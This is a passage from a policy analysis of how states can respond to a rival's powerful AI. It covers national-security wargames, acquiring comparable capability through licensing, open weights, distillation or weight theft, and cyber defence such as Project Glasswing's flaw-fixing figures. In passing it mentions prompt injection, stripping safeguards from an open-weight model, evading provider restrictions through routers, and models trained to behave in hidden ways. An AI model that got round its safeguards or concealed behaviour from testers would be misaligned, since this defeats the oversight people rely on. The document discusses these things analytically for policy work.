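The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, since nobody had agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes one. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and no overall assessment of which public systems were most exposed. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Participants discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. They found it more useful to give specific advice to the people most at risk than to issue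 a general warning to the public or say nothing.

### Opponents who can respond

The RAND scenarios are scripted, so the rival does not adapt to the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, people play the rivals as well. The game simulates a race to advanced AI among four or more governments or technology companies. It began in 2018 as free role-play, and its designers developed the first fully structured version at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019.

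Facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. They saw AI races destabilise the imagined world, and considered international cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also found that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their countries, a problem that an exercise with only government players can easily miss. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience rather than from a count of outcomes under controlled conditions. The game also starts from something like a race, so it can't be used to estimate how often real governments would choose to race.

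*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which CSIS used an AI agent as the opponent. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the United States, and the agent, also named Red Kraken, played China. The agent drew on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Humans made the American choices, unlike in wargames that test how language models make decisions in a crisis.

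The game is set in the summer of 2027. China has in effect quarantined Taiwan and is preparing cyberattacks to slow the movement of American forces. Each side distributes a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five are traditional targets such as ports, airports and freight rail. The other five involve newer weaknesses such as stolen credentials and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side wins a target if it places at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

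The lawmakers first spread their defences across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs in the second move, it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the government. In the third move the lawmakers still defended a broad range of targets, and the agent attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

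Part of this result follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. The attacker can win five targets by putting six tokens on each and ignoring the rest. The exercise illustrates how attackers look for what defenders have neglected, and how much armed forces depend on commercial software. But it is little evidence of whether the lawmakers would have preferred defence to another response, because the tokens were for defence.

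Defense One (2026) reports that participants also had to decide how closely to work with the private companies that operate infrastructure, and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Reporters had to leave the room so the lawmakers and their staff could speak more candidly. This may well have improved the discussion, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the players reached their decisions.

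In the game, the trained agent behaved much like documented Chinese hackers, as one would expect from its training material. But nobody compared its moves with those Chinese planners would make in the same crisis, so CSIS went too far in concluding that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing.

### Did the rival's AI change the players' strategy?

Only one of these studies worked like an experiment: two tabletop exercises that CSIS ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. If that holds generally, governments may respond to a rival with powerful AI much as they would to any other rival.

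The researchers invented three countries so that players would think less about the United States and China. Players acted for Green State, which has nuclear weapons and has promised to defend its small ally, Orange State. The rival, Purple State, also has nuclear weapons and claims some of Orange State's waters. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but told only one group how advanced Purple State's military and government AI was.

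In the first round, each player chose three measures from a list of 24. The list covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, with six levels of severity for each. Purple State then followed a fixed script, whatever the players did. It attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, and in the third round it also attacked Green State, including its intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

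Players who knew about Purple State's AI and those who did not showed no significant difference in the kinds of measures they first chose, or in how severe these were. In both groups, more than 60% of players combined several kinds, and nobody relied on military measures alone. When they had to attack Purple State's military networks, players who knew about the AI discussed slowing the crisis by confusing the systems that advised its leaders, while the others preferred to attack its weapons. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

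In the third round, players' choices differed significantly depending on whether they knew about Purple State's AI. Those who knew chose limited strikes and tried to leave both sides a way out. Those who did not know responded more aggressively, though without nuclear weapons. They called this "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that a harder strike might persuade Purple State to stop. A government that hides what its AI can do may therefore provoke a stronger attack than one that reveals it.

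Both results are weaker than they look. CSIS varied whether the players knew the level of Purple State's AI, not the level itself, and the group that knew had a rival about equal to its own side. Nobody faced a rival known to be ahead, which is the case that matters most here. CSIS recommends testing more levels, including a rival with no such AI and one with more.

With only 29 players, the study could also have missed large differences. If 30% of all such officials would choose a forceful response when they knew about the rival's AI, and 50% when they did not, a standard test with 14 or 15 people in each group would miss this difference at least four times out of five. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not fully independent.

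The significant result about secrecy may be due to chance. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if none of the differences were real, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. The finding is plausible and worth testing again, but basing a policy on it would be risky.

### What wargames can and cannot show

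The table compares the exercises by size and by who responds to the players.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 10 to 16 per run (standard format) | Script |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run (standard format) | Script |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | Script |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | Script |
| RAND Europe's exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 per run | Script |
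| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Four or more sides per game | Other players |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Members of two House committees | AI agent |
| CSIS's 2023 exercises | 2 | 29 in total | Script |

Even the larger numbers can mislead, because people in the same room influence each other. The 119 participants in Viral Uplift played in ten groups. If a former cabinet member speaks first and everyone agrees, the notetaker hears a dozen people support what may be one person's idea. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not play exactly the same game.

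The players were also not always the people who would make these decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked partly for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and such people may take an AI crisis more seriously than a typical cabinet would. It also invited some officials without technical expertise to make the mix of players more realistic.

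Most of the exercises put Americans in charge of American policy. Nobody played Beijing in the European exercises, so they don't show how China might respond either. The second turn of Two Moonshots would make a good exercise for Chinese officials. They would learn that an American company claims to have AGI and is asking Washington for help, and would have to decide whether to wait, catch up or interfere. There is no reason to assume they would choose as Americans do. CSIS also wanted more players from outside the United States.

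Scripts limit what players can learn about their own choices. In the RAND exercises, a group that recommends a reckless attack does not face retaliation as a result, and no one loses an election, an ally or a power station. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results, because some players may be bolder with nothing at stake, while others may be calmer than they would be after several nights without sleep.

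For these reasons, we can't use the exercises to predict what a government will do. They also don't test which response works. Players can recommend stealing a model without anyone having to break into a guarded data centre, and those who suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons did not have to find out whether these would stop an AI that had spread around the world.

Wargames are good at revealing questions that planners have overlooked. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to shut down selected machines and discovered that they did not know whether the government could. Officials can investigate this after the game by asking manufacturers and testing the shutdown switches, and the answer does not depend on how realistic the scenario was. Similarly, a European government with no agreed threshold for an AI crisis can set one.

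### Do "day after" scenarios exaggerate the danger?

RAND's method belongs to a tradition that has critics. The method's name recalls *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. RAND used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise that researchers ran six times between January and June 1995. The exercise was set in a future conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and fought the United States and its allies.

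In *The Day After 2*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) argues that such stories have misled cyber policy for thirty years. In these stories, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and only a disaster or fear of the scenario makes Washington act. Journalists then treat the exercise as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried. In a RAND scenario from the 1990s, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. In the actual war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of its responses.

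Lawson mainly criticises AI companies. *Axios* reported in October 2026 that they were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson considers such scenarios "useful fiction" that can serve as sophisticated marketing. A company that persuades lawmakers to expect a disaster may also persuade them to adopt the policies it wants.

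False alarms can also draw attention away from other dangers. Lawson argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026) that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. A government that prepares only for a spectacular AI attack could similarly neglect ordinary intrusions, or a rival gaining ground through trade and industry.

The criticism also applies in part to the think tanks. Red Kraken's players were members of Congress, and CSIS afterwards recommended that Congress pay for more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS. Some donors to RAND's AGI work, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, are known for their concern about AI risks, although RAND says donors do not influence its findings. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence of the threat outside the exercises.

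Lawson accepts that planning for an uncertain future is worthwhile, and notes that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. Wargame designers defend their work in similar terms. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues add that games are useful precisely when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. On this view, Iran's weak cyberattacks do not show that the exercises of the 1990s were a waste of time.

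The defence is convincing as long as RAND uses the games to find gaps in American plans. But Girven also describes them as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. For the games to provide that kind of evidence, the designers would need to record each player's choice before the discussion, change one part of the scenario at a time and keep the rest fixed. Smith and colleagues may take a step in this direction by repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker, to find out whether that ability would help them respond.

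## Acquisition: building, buying, copying or stealing the same capability

The players in Cyber Surprise wanted both to acquire the Chinese model and to build an American equivalent. A responder can acquire such a system to match the rival's power, which means running an equally good system on a similar scale. It can also do so to study the rival's system and defend against it, and a single copy, or even a paid account, may be enough for that.

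In the opening example, a government with one copy of the flaw-finding system could use it to search its banks' software for flaws and repair them. It would need some computers and a few skilled people, but no programme to train the next version. To match the rival's attacks, it would need far more computing power and a way to keep up as the rival improves its system.

| Route | To match the rival | To study its system |
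|---|---|---|
| Crash national programme | Yes, if it finishes in time | Poor, because the new system will behave differently |
| Buying or licensing | Only as long as the seller agrees | Good if the rival itself sells access |
| Open-weight release | Up to the level of the release | Very good if the rival released the system in question |
| Distillation | Partly, in selected skills | Limited, because the result only imitates the original |
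| Theft of weights | Yes, with enough chips and staff | Very good |

### A crash national programme

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Such a programme needs chips, electricity, data and experienced researchers, most of whom already work for companies. A government would therefore probably fund existing laboratories, as players in Two Moonshots recommended, before trying to set up its own.

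A country whose companies already train frontier models (the most capable at a given time) may need only months to match a rival's system. One that first has to build data centres and find staff will probably need years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that catching up with the best models is easier than going beyond them, because extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements.

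The programme may still finish too late. The original Manhattan Project took almost three years, and an AI developer would replace its system several times in that period. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so the rival may notice the programme and speed up its own work. And a model the responder builds independently won't necessarily find the same flaws that the rival's model finds, so a government that only wants to protect its banks should look for a quicker route first.

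### Buying or licensing access

A government with a capable AI company at home or in an allied country can sign a contract with that company within days or weeks, although installing the model on secure networks takes longer. The government usually gets a system similar to the rival's. To study the rival's own system, it would have to become the rival's customer, and the rival can refuse. For instance, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

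The main risk is dependence on a supplier that can raise its prices, change its terms or obey an order from its government to stop. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that this was starting to happen with Chinese models. New licences require some big companies to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' use of the country's best models. The committees compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread so widely that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

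The comparison is useful but incomplete. The committees point out that an AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast, but a customer that uses the model through a standard interface may be able to switch suppliers without replacing any equipment. A government can prepare to switch by testing a second model before it needs one.

### Using an open-weight release

If the rival publishes its model's weights, the responder can download them the same day. The responder needs enough computing power to run the model and people who can adapt it. Its engineers can test the model on their own computers without revealing their queries to the rival. The rival may stop publishing new versions, but it can't disable a copy that someone else already has.

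In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an openly available Chinese network security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could have run the same tool against their own networks first.

When a rival publishes its model, everyone else can acquire the same capability. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A defender may want to do this too, since a model that refuses to write exploits is of limited use for identifying which flaws matter. But the rival may keep its best model for itself, so the defender could end up preparing for a weaker system than the one it faces.

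### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. AI companies regularly use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as programming, and collects many questions that require it.
2. The teacher answers them, if possible with its reasoning.
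3. People or another program remove the wrong and badly written answers.
4. The developer trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that, given each question, it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer.
5. The developer tests the student on new questions and collects more examples of the kinds it gets wrong.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI for new answers.

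The teacher model can also grade the student model's own answers, and the developer then rewards the student for answers with high grades.

A developer can begin distilling a new teacher model as soon as it is available, but distillation cannot reproduce all of the teacher's abilities, and the developer still needs chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

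The flaw-finding system poses a more basic problem, because a responder can distil only a model it can query. If the rival keeps the system inside its intelligence service, outsiders see only the attacks. They can learn from captured code, but they cannot ask the system to attack a thousand other programs and explain how it did so.

### The dispute over American models

Most of the public evidence on distillation between rivals concerns Chinese companies and American models, so China is the responder here. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the House select committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions by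 using third-party routers, which pass requests on to the model.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. DeepSeek, whose R1 had caused most of the alarm, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

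Some of Anthropic's evidence is specific. Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its post does not include the underlying records for outsiders to check.

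Three American agencies made the broadest accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

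Some of the agencies' dates, however, conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it could not have used them for the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025.

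China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the technique is not illegal in itself, but neither point addresses the complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use.

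The American government has also defended ordinary distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called it vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration accused Moonshot of using the latter to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

Washington's measures have been fairly mild. In April, Kratsios issued a memo telling federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers and help them improve their defences, but The Next Web noted that it was not binding and carried no sanctions. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the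 AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November.

AsiaOne reported that American officials also raised the matter with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, and that Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the United States had not put any company on its trade blacklist because of distillation. By then, Anthropic had made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation.

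It is unclear how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies say Z.ai distilled billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. One would expect distillation to produce a score like that, but an independent developer a few months behind could also have reached it.

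### Stealing the weights

A stolen copy of an AI system is the same as the original, and theft may be the only way to get a system that the rival neither sells nor publishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot yet prevent such theft. They describe five security levels, the highest of which would protect a company even against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 most estimates put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. A state's own laboratory might be better protected.

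No government can count on stealing a rival's AI system by a given date. A spy agency that already has access might succeed in days, while another might try for years and fail. The stolen copy also starts to go out of date immediately. This may matter little to a responder that only wants to study the system, as long as the rival still uses the stolen version, but one that wants to match the rival would have to develop the copy further or steal again.

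Using the copy can also expose the theft. If the government in the opening example suddenly told its banks to repair 300 flaws that only the rival's system had found, the rival might guess what had happened and change its system. Before approving the operation, leaders need to decide whether they would repair the flaws at once and risk discovery, or leave some banks exposed to protect the secret. They also need to know who would run the model and on which computers, because someone else could steal the weights from them if their security is poor.

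A company has less choice than a state, because stealing a competitor's weights would generally be a crime.

### States without a frontier model

Most states have no frontier model and little prospect of building one soon. They can still study a rival's system if it is on sale or its weights are public. A small country that has downloaded a model needs far less computing power to search its electric utilities' software for flaws than a large country needs to serve millions of users.

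For a narrow task, such a state can also train its own small model. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. According to the review, researchers linked to the Chinese military distilled American models into specialised systems that run locally without vast computing resources. China has its own frontier developers, but a country without them could use the same approach, subject to the original model's terms of use. The papers describe what the researchers tried but don't establish how well the systems would work in a war.

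To match a powerful rival, a state without a frontier model would have to rely on someone else's. If it subscribes to the newest model, the supplier can cut off its access. It can keep running a downloaded model regardless of what the supplier does, but that model will usually be older. The state could reasonably use both, with the downloaded model as a reserve for essential services.

Allies can pool money and computing power, or ask a friendly company for early access. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, a country's position depended partly on whether its companies were among them. A government would do better to negotiate such access before a crisis, when the supplier has fewer urgent requests.

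### Does acquisition feed a dangerous race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, even for a country that cares only about its own interests. By their definition, a country races if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others. That includes a crash programme to overtake the rival, but not downloading or stealing one model to protect the country's banks.

They represent the choice with payoffs for one country, which show only how it ranks the outcomes. Supporters of racing have the first column of numbers in mind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise it twice:

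| Outcome | Supporters' view | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters think racing is better whatever the rival does, because it scores 4 rather than 3 in one case and 2 rather than 0 in the other. The first revision reflects the risk of catastrophes such as loss of control, misuse or a preventive war. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only some of these risks, and racing leaves less time to learn how to do that. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

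The second revision reflects doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals might steal the leading model or sabotage the project, or the leader might lose control of its own system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, however, racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

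Suppose the rival will certainly race if the responder does, so that racing yields 1. Holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back is better on average if the chance that the rival races even if the responder holds back is below two in three. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are only a ranking, but the calculation shows that the responder needs to estimate that chance.

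A rival that has just deployed a powerful system may seem likely to race whatever others do, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic to be certain of this. They take no position on what to do if it were certain. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many of the best models had open weights. Chinese companies still publish strong models in late 2026, but Ferguson already sees two races under way.

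In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage and Kreps also disagree about speed. Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps replies, in effect, that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greater danger, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Her argument gives little support to secret programmes or theft, which would leave each side knowing less about the other.

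### Hidden flaws, missing chips and retaliation

A copied model may have flaws that its new owner doesn't notice. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Developers can train such differences into a model. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A distilled model can also pick up errors planted on purpose. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

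This is a strong reason not to connect a copied model to a power grid, but a much weaker reason not to study one, because a defender wants to know the flaws of the system it faces. An isolated copy of the original weights is useful for that, while a model distilled from the original may have different flaws.

Another objection is that weights are useless without chips and skilled staff. To match the rival, the responder may need thousands of chips and people who can improve the model as well as run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a thief can catch up only if it has these skills, but add that AI systems may increasingly supply them. A responder that only wants to study the model needs far fewer chips and staff, but it should have both ready before it gets a copy.

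Finally, the rival may retaliate if it discovers a theft. Breaking into a laboratory to take the weights of a military system would be far more serious than distillation, in which companies only collected answers from models that were on sale. The victim may therefore not respond as slowly and cautiously as Washington did to distillation, when it spent most of 2026 on warnings, talks and draft laws. Even in that dispute, the possibility of American measures led Beijing to promise "resolute countermeasures". A government that stole the flaw-finding system purely for defence would also struggle to convince the rival of this, because it could use the same copy to attack.

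## Defence: reducing the harm the rival's system can do

A responder can start defending itself before it has a copy of the rival's system and without anyone's permission. Defending against the flaw-finding system in the opening example mostly takes ordinary cybersecurity work, but the responder has to do it much faster than usual.

### The layers of defence

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* builds on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework that divides cybersecurity into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In practice, a country facing the flaw-finding system would have to do roughly the following.

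A state would first look for flaws in its own software. It needs a good AI model to do the searching and a list of the software its banks and power stations run, including old programs that nobody has updated for years. It makes sense to start with programs that outsiders can reach over the internet and those that many organisations use.

Then it has to fix what it finds, which means checking that each flaw is real, writing a patch, making sure the patch doesn't break anything else and getting users to install it. A bank can often update a web server overnight, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Until then, the operator may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature. This reduces the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, and also protects against undiscovered flaws in that feature. The security researcher Halvar Flake called attack surface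 reduction "the one thing that reliably works". *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on such an effort across 25 open-source projects.

The rival will still know some flaws that the country has missed, so the country also has to detect intrusions. A bank, for example, might notice that an employee's account is copying the whole customer database at three in the morning, even if it doesn't know how the intruder got in. Detection also matters because patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, that China keeps dormant access to American water, energy, telecommunications and transport networks for use in a conflict. They recommend sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure and a national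 system for sharing information about threats in real time.

The next task is to limit how far an intruder can go. A power company can separate its office computers from those that control its turbines, and give each employee only the access they need. Someone who steals an accountant's password gets the accounts but can't shut down the turbines. Ferren and colleagues want to stop single intrusions from cascading across thousands of other victims, but they don't expect the United States to keep China out altogether.

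If an attack succeeds anyway, essential services have to keep running by other means. Engineers can operate switches by hand, and a bank can let customers withdraw a fixed amount of cash while its central records are offline. Staff need to practise these procedures, because the people who remember how to run a plant manually eventually retire.

Finally, to recover from an attack, the country needs backups that the rival could not reach. It must also close the security hole the rival used before reconnecting anything, or the rival could break in the same way again. If the rival has been quietly altering records for months, the latest backup will contain false records too, so the country also needs backups from before the changes began.

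### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested finding and fixing software flaws under unusually good conditions, because Anthropic wanted to help the defenders. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 initial partners access to the model so they could search their own code. By June it was extending access to more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

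Governments outside the United States had no power to order Anthropic to include them, but they could still benefit from many of the repairs. Anthropic used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use, and reported them to the people who maintain it. A bank in Brazil or China that runs the same software can install the patch even if its government has no access to the model. But these governments don't choose which programs Anthropic searches first, and software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, may not be searched.

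On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. On 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or about one in 16, according to a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). Although the share of flaws patched doubled between those dates, the number without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

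Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers. His figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.

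The larger number better measures repairs to open-source software, although it does not show how many users have installed those repairs. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Glasswing may therefore have achieved considerably more than the public figures show, but outsiders can't check this.

### Why fixes lag behind discoveries

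The main delay comes from people checking what the models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The service, OSS Scanner, gives projects free scans by Anthropic's strongest models and lets maintainers sort through the results themselves.

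This moves much of the checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked the company to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and were still assessing the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

That result is hard to reconcile with the fact that security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as real. But the firms had reviewed only about 17% of all findings, and the 94.2% includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws, 3,225 of them without outside review, so some of those probably need no patch.

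Maintainers also receive flaw reports from many other people using AI tools. Of the 93,450 flaws added to the main public catalogue this year, VulnCheck attributes only about 0.5% to Anthropic. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that AI has contributed to the recent rise in disclosed flaws by making them easier to find.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. He says 80% of these now have fixes, and he credits checking each flaw and attaching proof before a maintainer sees it. The sample is small and he is describing his own product, but his explanation fits the trouble at curl. A government that already has more findings than it can check should probably hire reviewers and programmers before it pays for more scanning.

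VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to the company. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to criticise a free competitor. More importantly, attackers would also exploit few flaws if defenders were fixing the dangerous ones in time. The figure also excludes the thousands of findings that are still secret.

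The defenders' head start lasted about five months, until anyone could download GLM-5.3. Nearly two months later, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched. A country that learns of a hostile deployment only after the attacks begin would have no head start.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers have long had an advantage in cyberspace, because a defender must protect every entrance and an attacker needs only one. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) found that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them monitor more systems and respond to attacks in real time. But it gave three reasons this might change.

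The first is cost, because the most capable AI models need far more computing power than older automated security tools, especially when they work on a problem for a long time. Suppose a thorough search for flaws costs $20,000 per program. A bank with 500 programs would have to spend $10 million, and more whenever the software changed, but an attacker could search five of them for $100,000. This argument is weaker for software that thousands of organisations use, because they can share the cost of one search and one patch.

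CNAS also expects AI to automate whole attacks, from choosing a target to doing the damage. Attacks could then keep pace with a military operation, and people would have less time to calm a crisis. Reliability remains a problem for defenders, because a hospital can't let an AI agent reconfigure its network if the agent sometimes breaks the wrong thing. Attackers can often tolerate such mistakes.

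CSIS thinks defenders can gain from AI if they give AI tools to the people who need them and speed up repairs. The greatest danger comes during the transition, when attackers already use new models but defenders still follow procedures built for human speed. CSIS notes that the best results from defensive AI still come from pilot projects and controlled tests. Defensive AI also creates new weaknesses, since attackers can use prompt injection or corrupt the data it relies on.

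Cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, although governments have described cyber weapons as strategic for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Michael Sulmeyer of RAND (2026) names three obstacles for attackers: predicting what an attack will do, working within complicated secrecy rules and assembling enough experts. He argues that the shortage of experts has mattered most, and that AI agents will relieve it.

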